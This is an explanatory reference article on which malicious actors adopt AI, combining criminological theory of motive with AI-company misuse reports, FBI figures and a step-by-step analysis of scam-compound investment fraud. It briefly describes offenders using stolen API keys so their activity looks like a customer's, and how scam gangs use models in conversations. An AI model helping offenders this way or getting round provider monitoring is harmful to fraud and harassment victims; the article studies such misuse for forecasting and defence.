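# Which malicious actors adopt AI automation, and why motive matters

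## Who are the malicious actors, and how do outsiders see their use of AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Most people use it for harmless purposes, but some use it to cheat, threaten, spy on or humiliate others. A fraudster can use a language model (the kind of generative AI that writes) to compose messages to thousands of strangers in languages the fraudster does not speak. A man tormenting a former partner can use the same model to write messages to her, perhaps in the style of a friend she trusts. The fraudster will take money from anyone, so each extra message is worth a little. Messaging a thousand other people would not help the man, because he wants to frighten one particular woman.

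Motive means what an offender wants from an offence, as distinct from the ability or the chance to commit it. Criminologists have long separated offences committed as a means to something else, usually money, from those committed for their own sake. The two kinds of offender probably want different things from a machine that works fast and cheaply, so motive may help explain who adopts AI. But the people who adopt it may simply be those with the skill, money and opportunity, whatever they want to do with it. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who the offenders are and what they do with AI, and both are hard to find out.

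### The offenders

Going by what they usually want, the offenders fall roughly into six classes.

| Class | What they usually want | A typical offence |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | Money from people they deceive | A fake investment scheme |
| Criminal intruders | Money from breaking into computer systems | Stealing a company's data and demanding payment to keep it private |
| Hackers seeking status | Standing among other hackers | Leaking a database to show that they could |
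| Harassers and sexual abusers | Control, revenge, sexual gratification | Circulating fake nude images of a classmate |
| States | Intelligence, influence, military advantage | Espionage, covert propaganda |
| Ideological offenders | Success or attention for a cause | A violent attack, or a break-in at a rival party's offices or website |

The categories overlap. A teenager who breaks into a company to impress friends may discover that the data sells, and a government's hacker may also steal for personal gain. Some classifications also put attackers who use AI in a separate category. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does this in its table of threat actors, where it lists their motive as "Whatever the operator's is". That entry is correct, and it is a good reason to drop the category, since using AI is a method that people with any of the motives above can adopt.

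### Why a capable model is not yet a forecast

Testing can show what a model is able to do, but not whether anyone will use it to do harm. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the problem into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility is whether a system can serve a given harmful purpose at all. Performance is how well, reliably and cheaply it serves that purpose, and whether it beats the tools offenders already have. Observed use is whether people actually use it that way. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. This was evidence about plausibility but did not settle performance, because nobody had compared the chatbot with an ordinary search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons gave a less clear picture of the threat.

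Before releasing a model, developers can study whether a misuse is plausible and how well the model performs at it. They can study observed use only after malicious actors have used the model. Goldstein and Sastry describe these actors' skills, resources and intentions as "difficult to ascertain". Analysts who guess at intentions tend to assume that an adversary will want what they would want in the adversary's place. In the 1980s, American officials worried that if encryption source code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. Instead, criminals used public encryption to hide material such as images of child sexual abuse from the police.

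Defenders can also prepare for an attack that hardly anyone wants to make. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point to adversarial examples, which are inputs such as photographs altered very slightly so that an image-recognition system misreads them. One founding paper on the subject, from 2013, has more than 7,700 citations from work on image classification alone. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a malicious actor doing harm in a working system with the mathematically optimised versions that researchers study, and people who wanted to fool a camera wore a mask instead.

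Lukošiūtė and Swanda propose that different features of a tool would tempt different offenders to adopt it. Lower costs should attract those who are after money, the chance to attack many targets at once should attract both them and politically motivated groups, and ease of use should attract opportunists with little experience. This list mixes motive with ability, since ease of use matters to beginners whatever they want. It would take evidence about actual offenders to tell which of the two drives adoption.

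### From talk to extra harm

That evidence varies in strength. An offender who writes online about using AI to build malicious software has shown interest, and one who gets a model to write some has tried it. Adoption means regular use of AI in offending, but even an offender who uses AI every day may do no more damage than before. Uplift is how much more harm an offender can do with AI than without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the company that makes the Claude models, breaks uplift down into speed, scale and depth.

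Writing on misuse often confuses evidence that offenders use AI with evidence that AI lets them do more harm (uplift). *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published about abuse of their models, and finds that offenders mostly use AI to speed up work they already did, such as gathering information, debugging malicious software and writing phishing messages (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). This is good evidence of use but weak evidence of uplift, because offenders who work faster may reach more victims or may only work fewer hours. Frequency also matters. Goldstein and Sastry note that one terrorist who asks a model once about a chemical weapon poses a very different risk from dozens of groups that ask routinely.

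How much an offender can do with AI also depends on the kind of system and who monitors its use. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions with little human direction, so it can take over several steps of an offence, while a chatbot might draft one message. A safeguard is any measure by an AI developer or platform that makes misuse harder, such as having the model refuse a request, or monitoring accounts and banning some of them. Monitoring and bans do not prevent misuse of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used.

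### Four windows on misuse

Offenders rarely explain themselves, so outsiders rely on AI companies' own reports, underground forums, police and complaint figures, and collections of press cases. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the use of AI in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or serious these uses are.

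A misuse report is a company's published account of harmful use that it found on its own services. Only the company sees the requests themselves, often while an operation is still being prepared, but it also chooses what to publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output). Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. They therefore show what capable offenders manage to do, but not how common each kind of misuse is. The seven areas also leave out harassment of private individuals and sexual abuse, so counting the report's cases by motive can't show whether people who torment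 an ex-partner use AI.

The selection of cases also affects how far to trust the report's argument that criminal and state-sponsored groups now differ chiefly in intent, because AI has given both the same capabilities. This would strongly support the view that motive is what counts, but a company that picks its most striking cases will mostly pick offenders who did something sophisticated, so differences in skill are likely to look smaller than they are. Anthropic also has a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks or investigations found them. In that sample, the company distinguishes high-risk from low-risk actors by orchestration, roughly the ability to direct AI through many steps of an operation. Anthropic is addressing a different question there, but orchestration is an ability that actors don't gain just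 by having a particular motive.

Even the broader sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught. No outside body checks how much a company's monitoring misses, a gap that Goldstein and Sastry pointed out in 2024. Some of the offenders in the September report used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software call a model, so their activity looked like the customer's. Anthropic says it cannot observe influence operations once they go live and depends on outside research to learn whether anyone read the propaganda.

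Underground forums, where offenders trade tools, stolen data and advice, let researchers observe a different group of malicious actors and read what they write to one another, including complaints and failures that no company would see. But these actors have their own motives for what they post. A seller of criminal software has reason to exaggerate what its AI can do, and a hacker who wants admiration may boast of a tool or sneer at it, depending on what the audience respects. Some malicious actors hardly appear on the forums, such as spies, who do not post about their work, and stalkers with one victim, who have nothing to buy or sell.

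Police and complaint figures are based on what victims report. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives the center's first count of complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 out of 1,008,597, or about 2%, with losses of $893 million. The count includes only complaints that mention AI, so it depends on what victims notice. In investment scams, complaints with a reported link to AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, and the FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That is probably true, but the gap does not show how much AI use goes unnoticed, because plenty of investment fraud must still rely on human labour, and a victim can mistake a skilled human liar for a machine.

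Measuring harm in dollars also gives more weight to financially motivated crime. In 2025, the FBI counted 763 AI-related complaints of harassment or stalking, with losses of about $1.4 million, and 4,356 of investment fraud. Investment fraud had about six times as many complaints but more than four hundred times the losses, and few stalking victims would measure what happened to them in money.

Then there are the collections of press cases. For the early period the standard reference is Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, who worked at Google DeepMind and elsewhere at Google. They gathered 191 cases that media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024, using a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites and a search by hand. Two researchers read each report independently and recorded the tactics, and where possible they also noted who was responsible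 and to what end. Because a case could involve several tactics, their breakdown by goal adds up to 249:

| Apparent goal | Tactics counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Swaying public opinion | 66 | 26.5% |
| Profit, such as mass-produced books or paid "undressing" services | 51 | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research and demonstrations | 37 | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
| Terrorism and extremism | 4 | 1.6% |
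| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% |
| All others | 27 | 10.8% |

Impersonating a real person was the most common tactic in the news reports that Marchal and colleagues studied, and most cases took very little technical skill. The data predate the wide use of agents, and about a seventh of the recorded "misuse" was researchers showing that something could be done. The reports included only three examples of cyberattacks in fourteen months, while a single company later banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year. Some of that difference must be growth, and the two teams counted different things. But a good part of it probably comes from relying on news reports, which miss break-ins that nobody noticed.

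*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) describes the same bias in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports and submissions. Misinformation may be over-represented there because it is meant to attract attention, which leads to detection. This makes motives harder to compare, since successful propagandists are more likely than successful thieves to appear in the news.

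Differences between collections of incidents don't reliably show a trend. In the data of Marchal and colleagues, images slightly outnumbered text. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a later study of real incidents, text outnumbers images by 219 to 93. This may not mean that offenders moved from images to text, because the later study also includes students who cheat and developers who scrape personal data.

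### Reading a motive from the outside

None of these records includes a motive, so observers infer it from the choice of victim, what the offender took and what happened next. Marchal and colleagues call their own reading of intent "an educated guess" in a footnote. It is hard to tell the motive from the act alone, since one person may make a sexual image to ruin a classmate and another to sell it on a paid website. Of the 22 cases of non-consensual sexual imagery of adults to which Marchal and colleagues could assign a goal, eleven were for profit, eight for harassment, two for fraud and one for political influence.

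Outside observers sometimes have good evidence of motive besides the use of AI. The FBI noticed that people who fake their voices in online job interviews cause little direct financial loss, and inferred that they "generally" want access to the employer's network. Anthropic concluded that an advertising firm behind about 70 fake news sites was working for whoever paid, partly because the sites took opposite political sides for different audiences. Without such evidence, the reasoning can be circular. If an investigator infers that an offender wanted money because the offender sent a million messages, that case can't help show that offenders who want money send more messages. A fair test of motive needs independent evidence, such as what happened to the proceeds or what the offender told a court or a friend, and outsiders lack it for most of the cases in these records.

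## Why would motive decide who gains from automation?

Even when outsiders can establish an offender's motive, it helps them forecast the use of AI only if people with different motives gain different things from the same tool. Criminologists first sorted offenders by motive to work out whom the threat of punishment would deter. The distinction is also relevant to automation, because punishment makes an offence riskier and automation makes it less work, and someone who offends for the sake of the act may pay little attention to either change.

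### Offences as means and offences as ends

In a 1967 article, the American sociologist William Chambliss argued that the law punishes most severely the people and crimes it is least able to deter. His argument depends on the distinction between instrumental offending, which is a means to something else, such as money or information, and expressive offending, in which the act itself, or the feeling it gives, is the reward. Most theft is instrumental, and many so-called crimes of passion are expressive. A burglar who fears prison can look for another way to get money, but a man who hits someone in a rage can't get what he wants another way, because what he wants is to hit that person.

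Thomas and Williams, in *Deterrence of Crime*, tested this idea in the early 1970s. They had 100 undergraduates, and then some of their faculty colleagues, rate how expressive six serious offences were, from homicide to burglary. They compared this ranking with four earlier studies of how strongly the rate of each offence was related to the likelihood of going to prison for it. In three of the four, the more expressive offences responded less to punishment, with rank correlations of −0.76, −0.64 and −0.64. In the other study the correlation was −0.04, which Thomas and Williams suspected was due to its statistical method. With only six offences, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance, so the result is suggestive at most.

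Thomas and Williams also redefined an offender's commitment. Chambliss meant commitment to crime as a way of life, whereas Thomas and Williams meant commitment to the particular act, including how much it matters to the offender compared with the alternatives and how central it is to their identity. By this definition, a murderer without a criminal record can be highly committed, and so can a professional criminal who offends for money but is also proud of being good at it. If a tool brought in the money but took over the skilled part of the work, this professional would get only some of what they wanted.

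The rational choice perspective is the best-known account of offenders as people who weigh their options. In *The Reasoning Criminal*, a collection first published in 1986, Cornish and Clarke (2017) assume that offenders try to benefit themselves and make decisions to that end, within the limits of their time, ability and information. They accept that this fits some offences better than others. They argue that each kind of crime should be studied separately, because different crimes may meet different needs. They also separate the decision to get involved in a kind of crime from the decision to commit a particular offence. Someone may become ready to burgle houses over several years, out of a need for money or excitement, and then choose a house in minutes. AI could affect either decision, by helping a working fraudster reach the next victim or by bringing in a person who would never have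 started without it.

*The Decision to Commit Crime* (Walters, 2015) argues that rational choice theory explains crimes committed for gain fairly well and expressive crimes less well, mainly because it leaves out emotion. The sociologist Jack Katz's 1988 book *Seductions of Crime* focuses on emotion, asking what it feels like to offend and why that feeling attracts people. One of its examples is shoplifting by college students. According to *The Seductions of Crime*, a Los Angeles Times article about the book, Katz regards the threat of being caught as an essential part of the thrill. If that is right, a machine that shoplifted safely and out of sight would be of no use to these students, even if it brought home more goods.

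Hacking may have a similar appeal. *The seductions of cybercrime* (Goldsmith and Wall, 2022) applies Katz's idea to young people who hack, pirate or look at illegal pornography online. Dutch research summarised by CEP, an organisation of European probation services, found that people who had committed offences possible only with computers, such as hacking, almost never gave money as their motive. Curiosity and learning were the most important motives. Some of them may have said so because curiosity sounds better than greed, and the sample probably includes few members of the gangs that extort companies for a living. But the research suggests that for a good number of hackers, working out how to get in is a large part of the appeal.

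### Offenders who want several things at once

Offenders are hard to sort into instrumental and expressive types because most of them seem to be both. Even armed robbers seem to have motives besides money. Hagan (1990) explains in *The Pleasures of Predation and Disrepute*, a review of Katz's book, that career robbers spend so much of their adult lives in prison that robbery is a poor way to make a living. Katz cites a survey of 2,200 prison inmates in which 40% of a group of "violent predators" agreed that committing a crime against an armed victim is an exciting challenge, compared with a quarter of the whole sample. Katz also judged that the robber had reasonable grounds to kill, for protection or to get away, in only 11 of 105 killings during robberies in Chicago.

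Hagan admires the book but finds some of its reasoning circular, because Katz concentrates on robbers who persist when it no longer makes sense and then explains their behaviour by a desire to go beyond reason. Most robbers give up when they meet serious resistance. Even among the "violent predators", only 40% agreed about the exciting challenge. The figures support only the conclusion that excitement matters to some robbers in addition to money.

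Feelings can also make an offender want to do less of the work. Walters describes a study of interviews with 76 robbers, in which fear was the dominant emotion before and during the robbery and happiness came afterwards. The robbery itself was something to get through. A fraudster who hates lying to people on the phone might likewise pay for a machine to do it, even if the machine were no cheaper.

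It's probably better to think about motives for the different parts of an offence than about types of offender. Somebody who breaks into company networks may love finding a way in but be bored by sorting through the stolen files. Given a capable agent, this person might have it sort the files but still do the break-in themselves. Motive is still useful for forecasting when motives are mixed, but the forecast has to specify which part of the work an offender would give up.

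### The case for opportunity

Some criminologists pose a more serious challenge because they think their field has spent too much effort on what offenders want. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a paper for Britain's interior ministry, Felson and Clarke (1998) argue that opportunity helps cause every kind of crime, since nobody can commit an offence that is physically impossible. They draw on routine activity theory, which Felson and Lawrence Cohen set out in 1979. In this theory, a crime such as burglary requires a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone capable of protecting it, so crime can rise even when no more people want to offend. Felson and Clarke report that when burglary rose in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, the best predictor of the yearly rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale. Televisions had become easier to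 carry, and more homes stood empty during the day as more women took full-time paid work.

Felson and Clarke argue that opportunity affects crimes of anger and desire as well as burglary. Fights are more common in large pubs full of young men who don't know each other and can't avoid jostling. In the United States, obscene and threatening phone calls became less common once caller identification let people see who was ringing. Their strongest example is suicide. In 1958, 5,298 people in England and Wales killed themselves, about half of them with household gas, which was then poisonous. Over the next two decades suppliers switched to non-poisonous gas, and by 1975 the total had fallen to 3,693. Few people seem to have turned to another method, although one might have expected more suicides in those years of economic uncertainty. If even an act with such deep personal causes depends on the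 means being at hand, harassment and sexual abuse surely do as well.

Clarke, who worked on these ideas at the ministry from the early 1970s, later described how long it took to claim outright that opportunity causes crime. His retrospective quotes a line of Felson's that sums up the position: "People make choices, but they cannot choose the choices available to them." On this view, AI is the latest technology to change the available choices, as lighter televisions did. The interesting questions would then be who can get hold of it and which victims it brings within reach.

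*Enduring Individual Differences and Rational Choice Theories of Crime* argues that routine activity and rational choice theories pay almost no attention to lasting differences in people's motivation to offend. That criticism is more about how strongly people are inclined to offend than about what they want from offending.

Felson and Clarke concede that offenders want different things, noting that car thieves include joyriders and people who want to take parts, sell the car, use it for another crime, or just get home. A joyrider looks for acceleration, a thief after parts may prefer an older model, and someone going home takes whatever is easiest. The law treats all of these as the same offence, but a car that is an excellent opportunity for one thief may be useless to another.

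Similarly, an AI tool that reaches a million strangers creates a million opportunities for a fraudster and at most one for a man fixated on his former partner. The number of suitable targets is a matter of opportunity, but it depends on what the offender wants, so it is hard to treat opportunity as a complete alternative to motive. Easy opportunities may also create motives. Goldsmith and Wall argue that features of the internet tempt young people into transgressions as well as making them possible.

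### What a tool is worth to three offenders

A little arithmetic shows how motive and ability could each affect the decision to use AI. The model here is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are made up:

Value per target = p·g + a·e − w·h − c

Here p is the chance that the offence succeeds, g is what success is worth to the offender, e is what carrying out the act is worth to the offender, and a is the share of the act that the offender does in person. The offence takes h hours, an hour of the offender's time is worth w, and tools cost c. An instrumental offender has a large g and an e near zero, while an expressive offender has a large e. Skill and equipment affect p, h and c. Any consistent units will do, and w is 5 in every case.

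| Offender | Method | p | g | a | e | h | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | By hand | 0.01 | 2000 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Fraudster | With AI | 0.008 | 2000 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Harasser who enjoys the exchange | By hand | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Harasser who enjoys the exchange | With AI | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Person who wants a fake image | By hand | 0.05 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 | −44.25 |
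| Person who wants a fake image | With AI | 0.9 | 15 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 16.5 |

The fraudster's AI fools 0.8% of targets, compared with 1% for the fraudster working by hand, but it is still the better choice because it saves almost two hours per target. The gain per target rises only from 10 to 15, and the fraudster can spend the saved time on other victims. In a 40-hour week, the fraudster can target 20 people by hand, for a total gain of 200, or 400 people with AI, for a total gain of 6,000.

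This assumes that there are always more victims and that they stay equally gullible. At some point there will be saturation, where more attempts bring less return because victims, platforms or rivals have adapted. But with these numbers, the fraudster still does better with AI than with a week of work by hand until AI's success rate falls below 0.075%, less than a tenth of where it started.

The harasser loses by using AI. Handing over four-fifths of the exchange saves him most of an hour, worth 4.5, but gives up enjoyment worth 24. Because there is only one victim, the time saved doesn't get him anything else he wants from the offence. But if half of the hour goes on finding the victim's new accounts and AI does only that searching, he still writes every message, so a stays at 1 and the value rises from 25 to 27. The harasser may also care about the victim's fear as well as the exchange.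 If her fear is worth 100 to him, using AI benefits him whenever it raises the chance of frightening her by more than 20 percentage points. Harassers who mainly want control may therefore behave more like the fraudster.

The person who wants a fake image is perhaps the most worrying of the three. Without AI, this person would need ten hours to make a picture that would probably be no good, so they don't try. With AI, the offence takes six minutes and usually works. AI makes this person an offender by supplying a missing skill, without changing their motive.

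This case also shows the limits of the popular idea that technology is "merely a magnifier" of human intent and capacity, a description by the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama that Luu and Samuel (2025) quote in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*. AI lets people make convincing images even if they had no capacity to magnify. Luu and Samuel recognise that AI helps novices too, and they expect its release to go along with an overall increase in malicious activity online. To test this, they examine reports of malicious internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams from about a year before and a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An overall increase would not show whether motive or ability matters more, because either could produce one.

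The model leaves out many things, including the risk of arrest, which would be partly a benefit for Katz's shoplifters. Offenders also don't make such calculations, and Cornish and Clarke themselves concluded from studies of shoplifters, robbers and others that economic models of this type fail to capture how offenders think. But people can notice that a tool disappoints them, and stop using it, without calculating anything.

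### Five predictions

Applied to the main classes of offender, this reasoning gives five predictions. They were made after many cases of AI misuse had become public by late 2026, so fitting those cases is only weak evidence for them. It would be stronger evidence if they also matched the details, such as which tasks offenders automate, or cases that come to light later.

Fraudsters should gain the most from automation, because few of them need to do the lying in person to enjoy the proceeds, and they can spend the time they save on more victims. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's proposal about which tool features tempt which offenders already includes part of this prediction. The prediction would be wrong if fraudsters who use AI regularly did not reach more victims or take more money per hour than similar fraudsters without it, or if another class of offender increased its output by more. Because harm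 may be measured in money for one class and in frightened people for another, the fairest comparison is probably between each class's harm before and after it adopted AI.

Harassers and sexual abusers will probably gain from the skills AI provides, but not from having it carry out the abuse. They will probably use it to make images, clone voices or find information, and keep doing the threatening or humiliating themselves. The prediction would fail if many stalkers handed whole conversations with their victims to an agent and kept doing so after the novelty wore off. It doesn't cover people who use sexual images to extort money from victims, or people who make such images to sell, who are in business and will probably behave like fraudsters.

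Hackers who care about status can be expected to resist tools that devalue their skill because, as Thomas and Williams point out, an act can be central to a person's idea of who they are. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) applies a related idea from the communication scholar Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread. Rogers listed several qualities that make people more likely to adopt something new, including a clear advantage over what they already use and compatibility with their needs and values. An excellent AI hacking tool could offer the advantage and still clash with the values of people who admire hard-won expertise.

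Hackers may reject a tool because it doesn't work or because they think its maker is spying on them, which is easy to mistake for this kind of resistance but has nothing to do with motive. The prediction is that hackers with little interest in money will hold back even from tools that work well. It would fail if they took up good tools as fast as hackers who sell what they steal, or if using AI cleverly became a way to earn admiration. That second possibility seems quite likely in the long run, since hackers have always used software that other people wrote, and directing a team of agents could become a skill in its own right.

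We would expect states to use AI even where it isn't profitable. A government may value a small chance of a strategic advantage very highly, and the officials who choose a tool don't pay for it themselves. They may also want their staff to gain experience with it, or worry that a rival will adopt it first. But almost any use of AI by a state could count as support for this prediction, because both worthless and successful operations fit it. A stricter, more testable prediction is that states will keep using AI in operations with no visible results for longer than criminals will.

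Violent ideological offenders should gain little from automation. A person planning an attack usually means to carry it out once, so saving time on each attempt is less valuable to them than to someone who repeats an offence hundreds of times. Some also see their own presence or sacrifice as part of the message. A series of attacks in which AI carried out steps that had previously held such people back would refute this prediction, as would a group that mounted more attacks after handing its planning to agents. An attacker who learned something dangerous from a chatbot would not refute it, because that is borrowed skill, as in the case of the fake image, rather than automation. Such borrowing could still matter a great deal, even if it were rare. Propaganda is a separate activity, and extremists who produce a lot of it might gain as much from automation as advertisers do.

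### The rival prediction

Alternatively, skill, money and access might decide who adopts AI, with motive adding nothing once these are known. This view has considerable support. Some of the most elaborate uses require people who can set up agents and keep them running, and Anthropic used roughly this ability to sort the accounts it banned by risk. Rogers's list also includes complexity, meaning how hard an innovation is to understand and use, which depends on the user's skill.

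The claim that skill decides who gains from automation could mean two opposite things. Skilled offenders may gain most because they can direct AI through a whole operation, or unskilled offenders may gain most because AI does what they can't. If either outcome counts as support, no evidence could overturn the claim. Early forum data don't settle which is right. Dupont and colleagues assessed the technical level of 163 conversations about AI on cybercrime forums between January and July 2025 and rated 39.9% low, 28.2% medium and 31.9% high. Interest in AI was not confined to experts or beginners. But the ratings apply to conversations, and an expert and a beginner can take part in the same one. Talking about AI also may not lead to adopting it.

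The rival prediction would be wrong if offenders with similar skill, money and access used AI in systematically different ways depending on what they wanted. If motive made no difference among such offenders, the five predictions would be much less interesting. The best test would compare two offenders who differ only in motive, such as two competent programmers, one of whom defrauds strangers while the other stalks a former partner. Both should build agents and let them run on their own if ability decides how offenders use AI. If motive matters, the stalker might use an agent to find out where his former partner has moved, but he will write to her himself.

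## Which steps of a crime can AI take over?

A stalker who lets an AI agent find an address but writes every message himself has automated one step of his offence. Criminologists break offences into steps using crime scripts, which list in order what an offender must do, from preparation to getting away with the proceeds. Most offences mix work that AI does well, such as writing, with work it can hardly do, such as carrying cash. A crime's script is therefore a better guide than its name to how useful automation is to an offender.

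### Crimes as scripts

Cornish (1994), in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had suggested that people store knowledge of routine events in something like a theatre script. Anyone who knows the restaurant script knows to go in, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave, and can adapt it to a cafeteria. Cornish thought offenders know their crimes in much the same way. A mugger on the subway prepares, enters the station, waits for the right conditions, takes the steps leading up to the theft, commits it, deals with the aftermath, gets out, and later sells the jewellery.

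Cornish wanted to help prevent crime, and each step is a chance to interrupt it. Listing every step also helps keep people from overlooking the ones that don't concern them. Police, who are mostly concerned with detection, may study how thieves disguise a stolen car and neglect the rest of the theft. Research on AI misuse can have the same bias. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) divides fraud into six stages at which criminals might seek information, from planning to scaling up, but none of them is money laundering. That is reasonable in a test of what chatbots will tell people, but a forecast that used only these stages would overstate how much of a fraud AI can do.

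Cornish also held that scripts depend on motive. A joyrider can abandon a stolen car, while a thief who means to export it has to hide it, disguise it, find a buyer and deliver it. So motive affects the use of AI by determining which steps a crime involves, as well as which ones the offender enjoys. Someone who wants a fake nude image of a classmate needs a photograph, a tool and perhaps somewhere to post the result. They have no proceeds to launder, and AI can do most of the work.

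### A fraud in six steps

A relationship-based investment fraud has a much longer script. The fraudster befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks, then persuades them to put their savings into a fake investment platform. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) combines 50 studies of online romance scams into a script of nine scenes. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked inside the Southeast Asian compounds where gangs run the investment version. Most were low-level workers, and most of those workers were survivors of trafficking. Six steps are enough here.

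**Preparation** is mostly text and code. Gangs write playbooks that tell workers what to say, and they need a convincing investment website. AI can help with both, but both were already inexpensive. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a replica trading site, including its source code, cost a little over $200. Gangs also need compounds, which are purpose-built or modified buildings that meet precise requirements, according to *Minimizing risks of criminal exposure to scam compounds in corporate supply chains* (Kennedy and Southern, 2026). Managers also have to secure protection from local authorities. AI can't provide the buildings or the protection, though a gang that needed fewer workers would need less space.

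**Finding targets** involves working with text and data. Some fraudsters message large numbers of people, while others look for signs of wealth or loneliness, or buy "sucker lists" of earlier victims. Workers then ask about jobs, family and investments and drop anyone too poor or too sceptical. AI can write a different opening message for every recipient and sort the replies. Fraudsters still need accounts to send the messages from, and workers often set these up with identity documents that cost $70 to $100 each. Close checks on a platform's users may therefore slow this step more than writing the messages does.

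**Conversation** takes the most labour, and AI is well suited to it because nearly all of it is text and it follows a plan. Asyalı et al. (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, studied documents that guide these operations and found systematic tactics for winning trust and commitment. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 into 2025 reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in the victim's messages and copied out a reply, or had the model translate or polish a draft. But none of the insiders described a gang that had automated the whole trust-building stage. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers cost less than access to a model. Models have become much more capable since those interviews, so that comparison may already have changed.

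The conversation ends with the request for money. At this step, the gangs passed the victim to senior staff, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. A model could write the request, since it is also text, but the managers thought that was too risky.

A **false identity** consists of images, video and documents. Fraudsters have long used stolen photographs, and some now use generated faces. Gressel and colleagues found that face-swapping in short video calls was routine. AI can also produce a picture of a passport, but not a physical passport. The picture may be enough to convince a victim, but it may not satisfy a bank that wants to see a live customer.

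**Payment** can be only partly automated. The fake platform that displays the victim's imaginary gains is software, but someone has to control the account that receives the real money, whether it comes by bank transfer, cryptocurrency, gift card or money-transfer office. A bank can refuse the payment or freeze the account, however convincing the conversation with the victim was.

**Laundering** turns the money into something the gang can spend safely. Software can already split cryptocurrency among many addresses without generative AI, but the gang eventually needs people, either brokers who exchange large sums or money mules, who let others move money through their accounts. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan note that some victims end up as mules themselves. Much of this depends on trust between criminals, since a gang can't sue a broker who keeps the money. Criminals manage this problem through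 online markets where they meet and trade, and through groups organised enough to count as firms, with managers, coders, street criminals and protectors (Lusthaus, 2025). A model can negotiate with a broker, but it can't give the gang a reason to trust him, and easily made fake identities probably make strangers harder to trust.

The steps of a fraud don't always run in order. When a victim resists paying, fraudsters often return to flattery and affection, and some come back after the fraud is over, posing as investigators who can recover the lost money. Each return adds conversation, so AI may be able to do a larger share of a fraud than if each step happened only once.

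### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose one fraudster carries out the whole script alone and spends 100 hours, an invented figure, on each successful fraud. Preparation includes finding targets, and laundering includes collecting the payment.

| Step | Hours without AI | Speed-up | Hours with AI | Share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 15 | 5 times | 3 | 9% |
| Conversation | 60 | 10 times | 6 | 18% |
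| False identity | 5 | none | 5 | 15% |
| Laundering | 20 | none | 20 | 59% |
| Total | 100 | 2.9 times | 34 | 100% |

The fraudster does three-quarters of the work five or ten times faster, yet finishes only 2.9 times as many frauds in the same hours. Laundering takes no longer than before, but it has grown from a fifth of the work to well over half, and it now limits how often the fraudster can complete the whole script.

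In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor k and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. If AI speeds up only conversation, f is 0.6 and k is 10, so S is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 2.5 here, however large k becomes. If AI speeds up several steps, each adds its own f/k to the denominator, and the example becomes 1/(0.25 + 0.15/5 + 0.6/10), which is about 2.9 again.

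Suppose a much better model makes conversation 100 times faster instead of 10. The total falls from 34 hours to 28.6, and the overall speed-up rises from 2.9 to 3.5. If the fraudster instead keeps the old model and halves the time spent laundering the money, the total falls to 24 hours and the speed-up reaches 4.2. Past a certain point, a fraudster gains more from faster laundering than from a better chatbot, so forecasting the growth of fraud from conversation quality alone would be a mistake.

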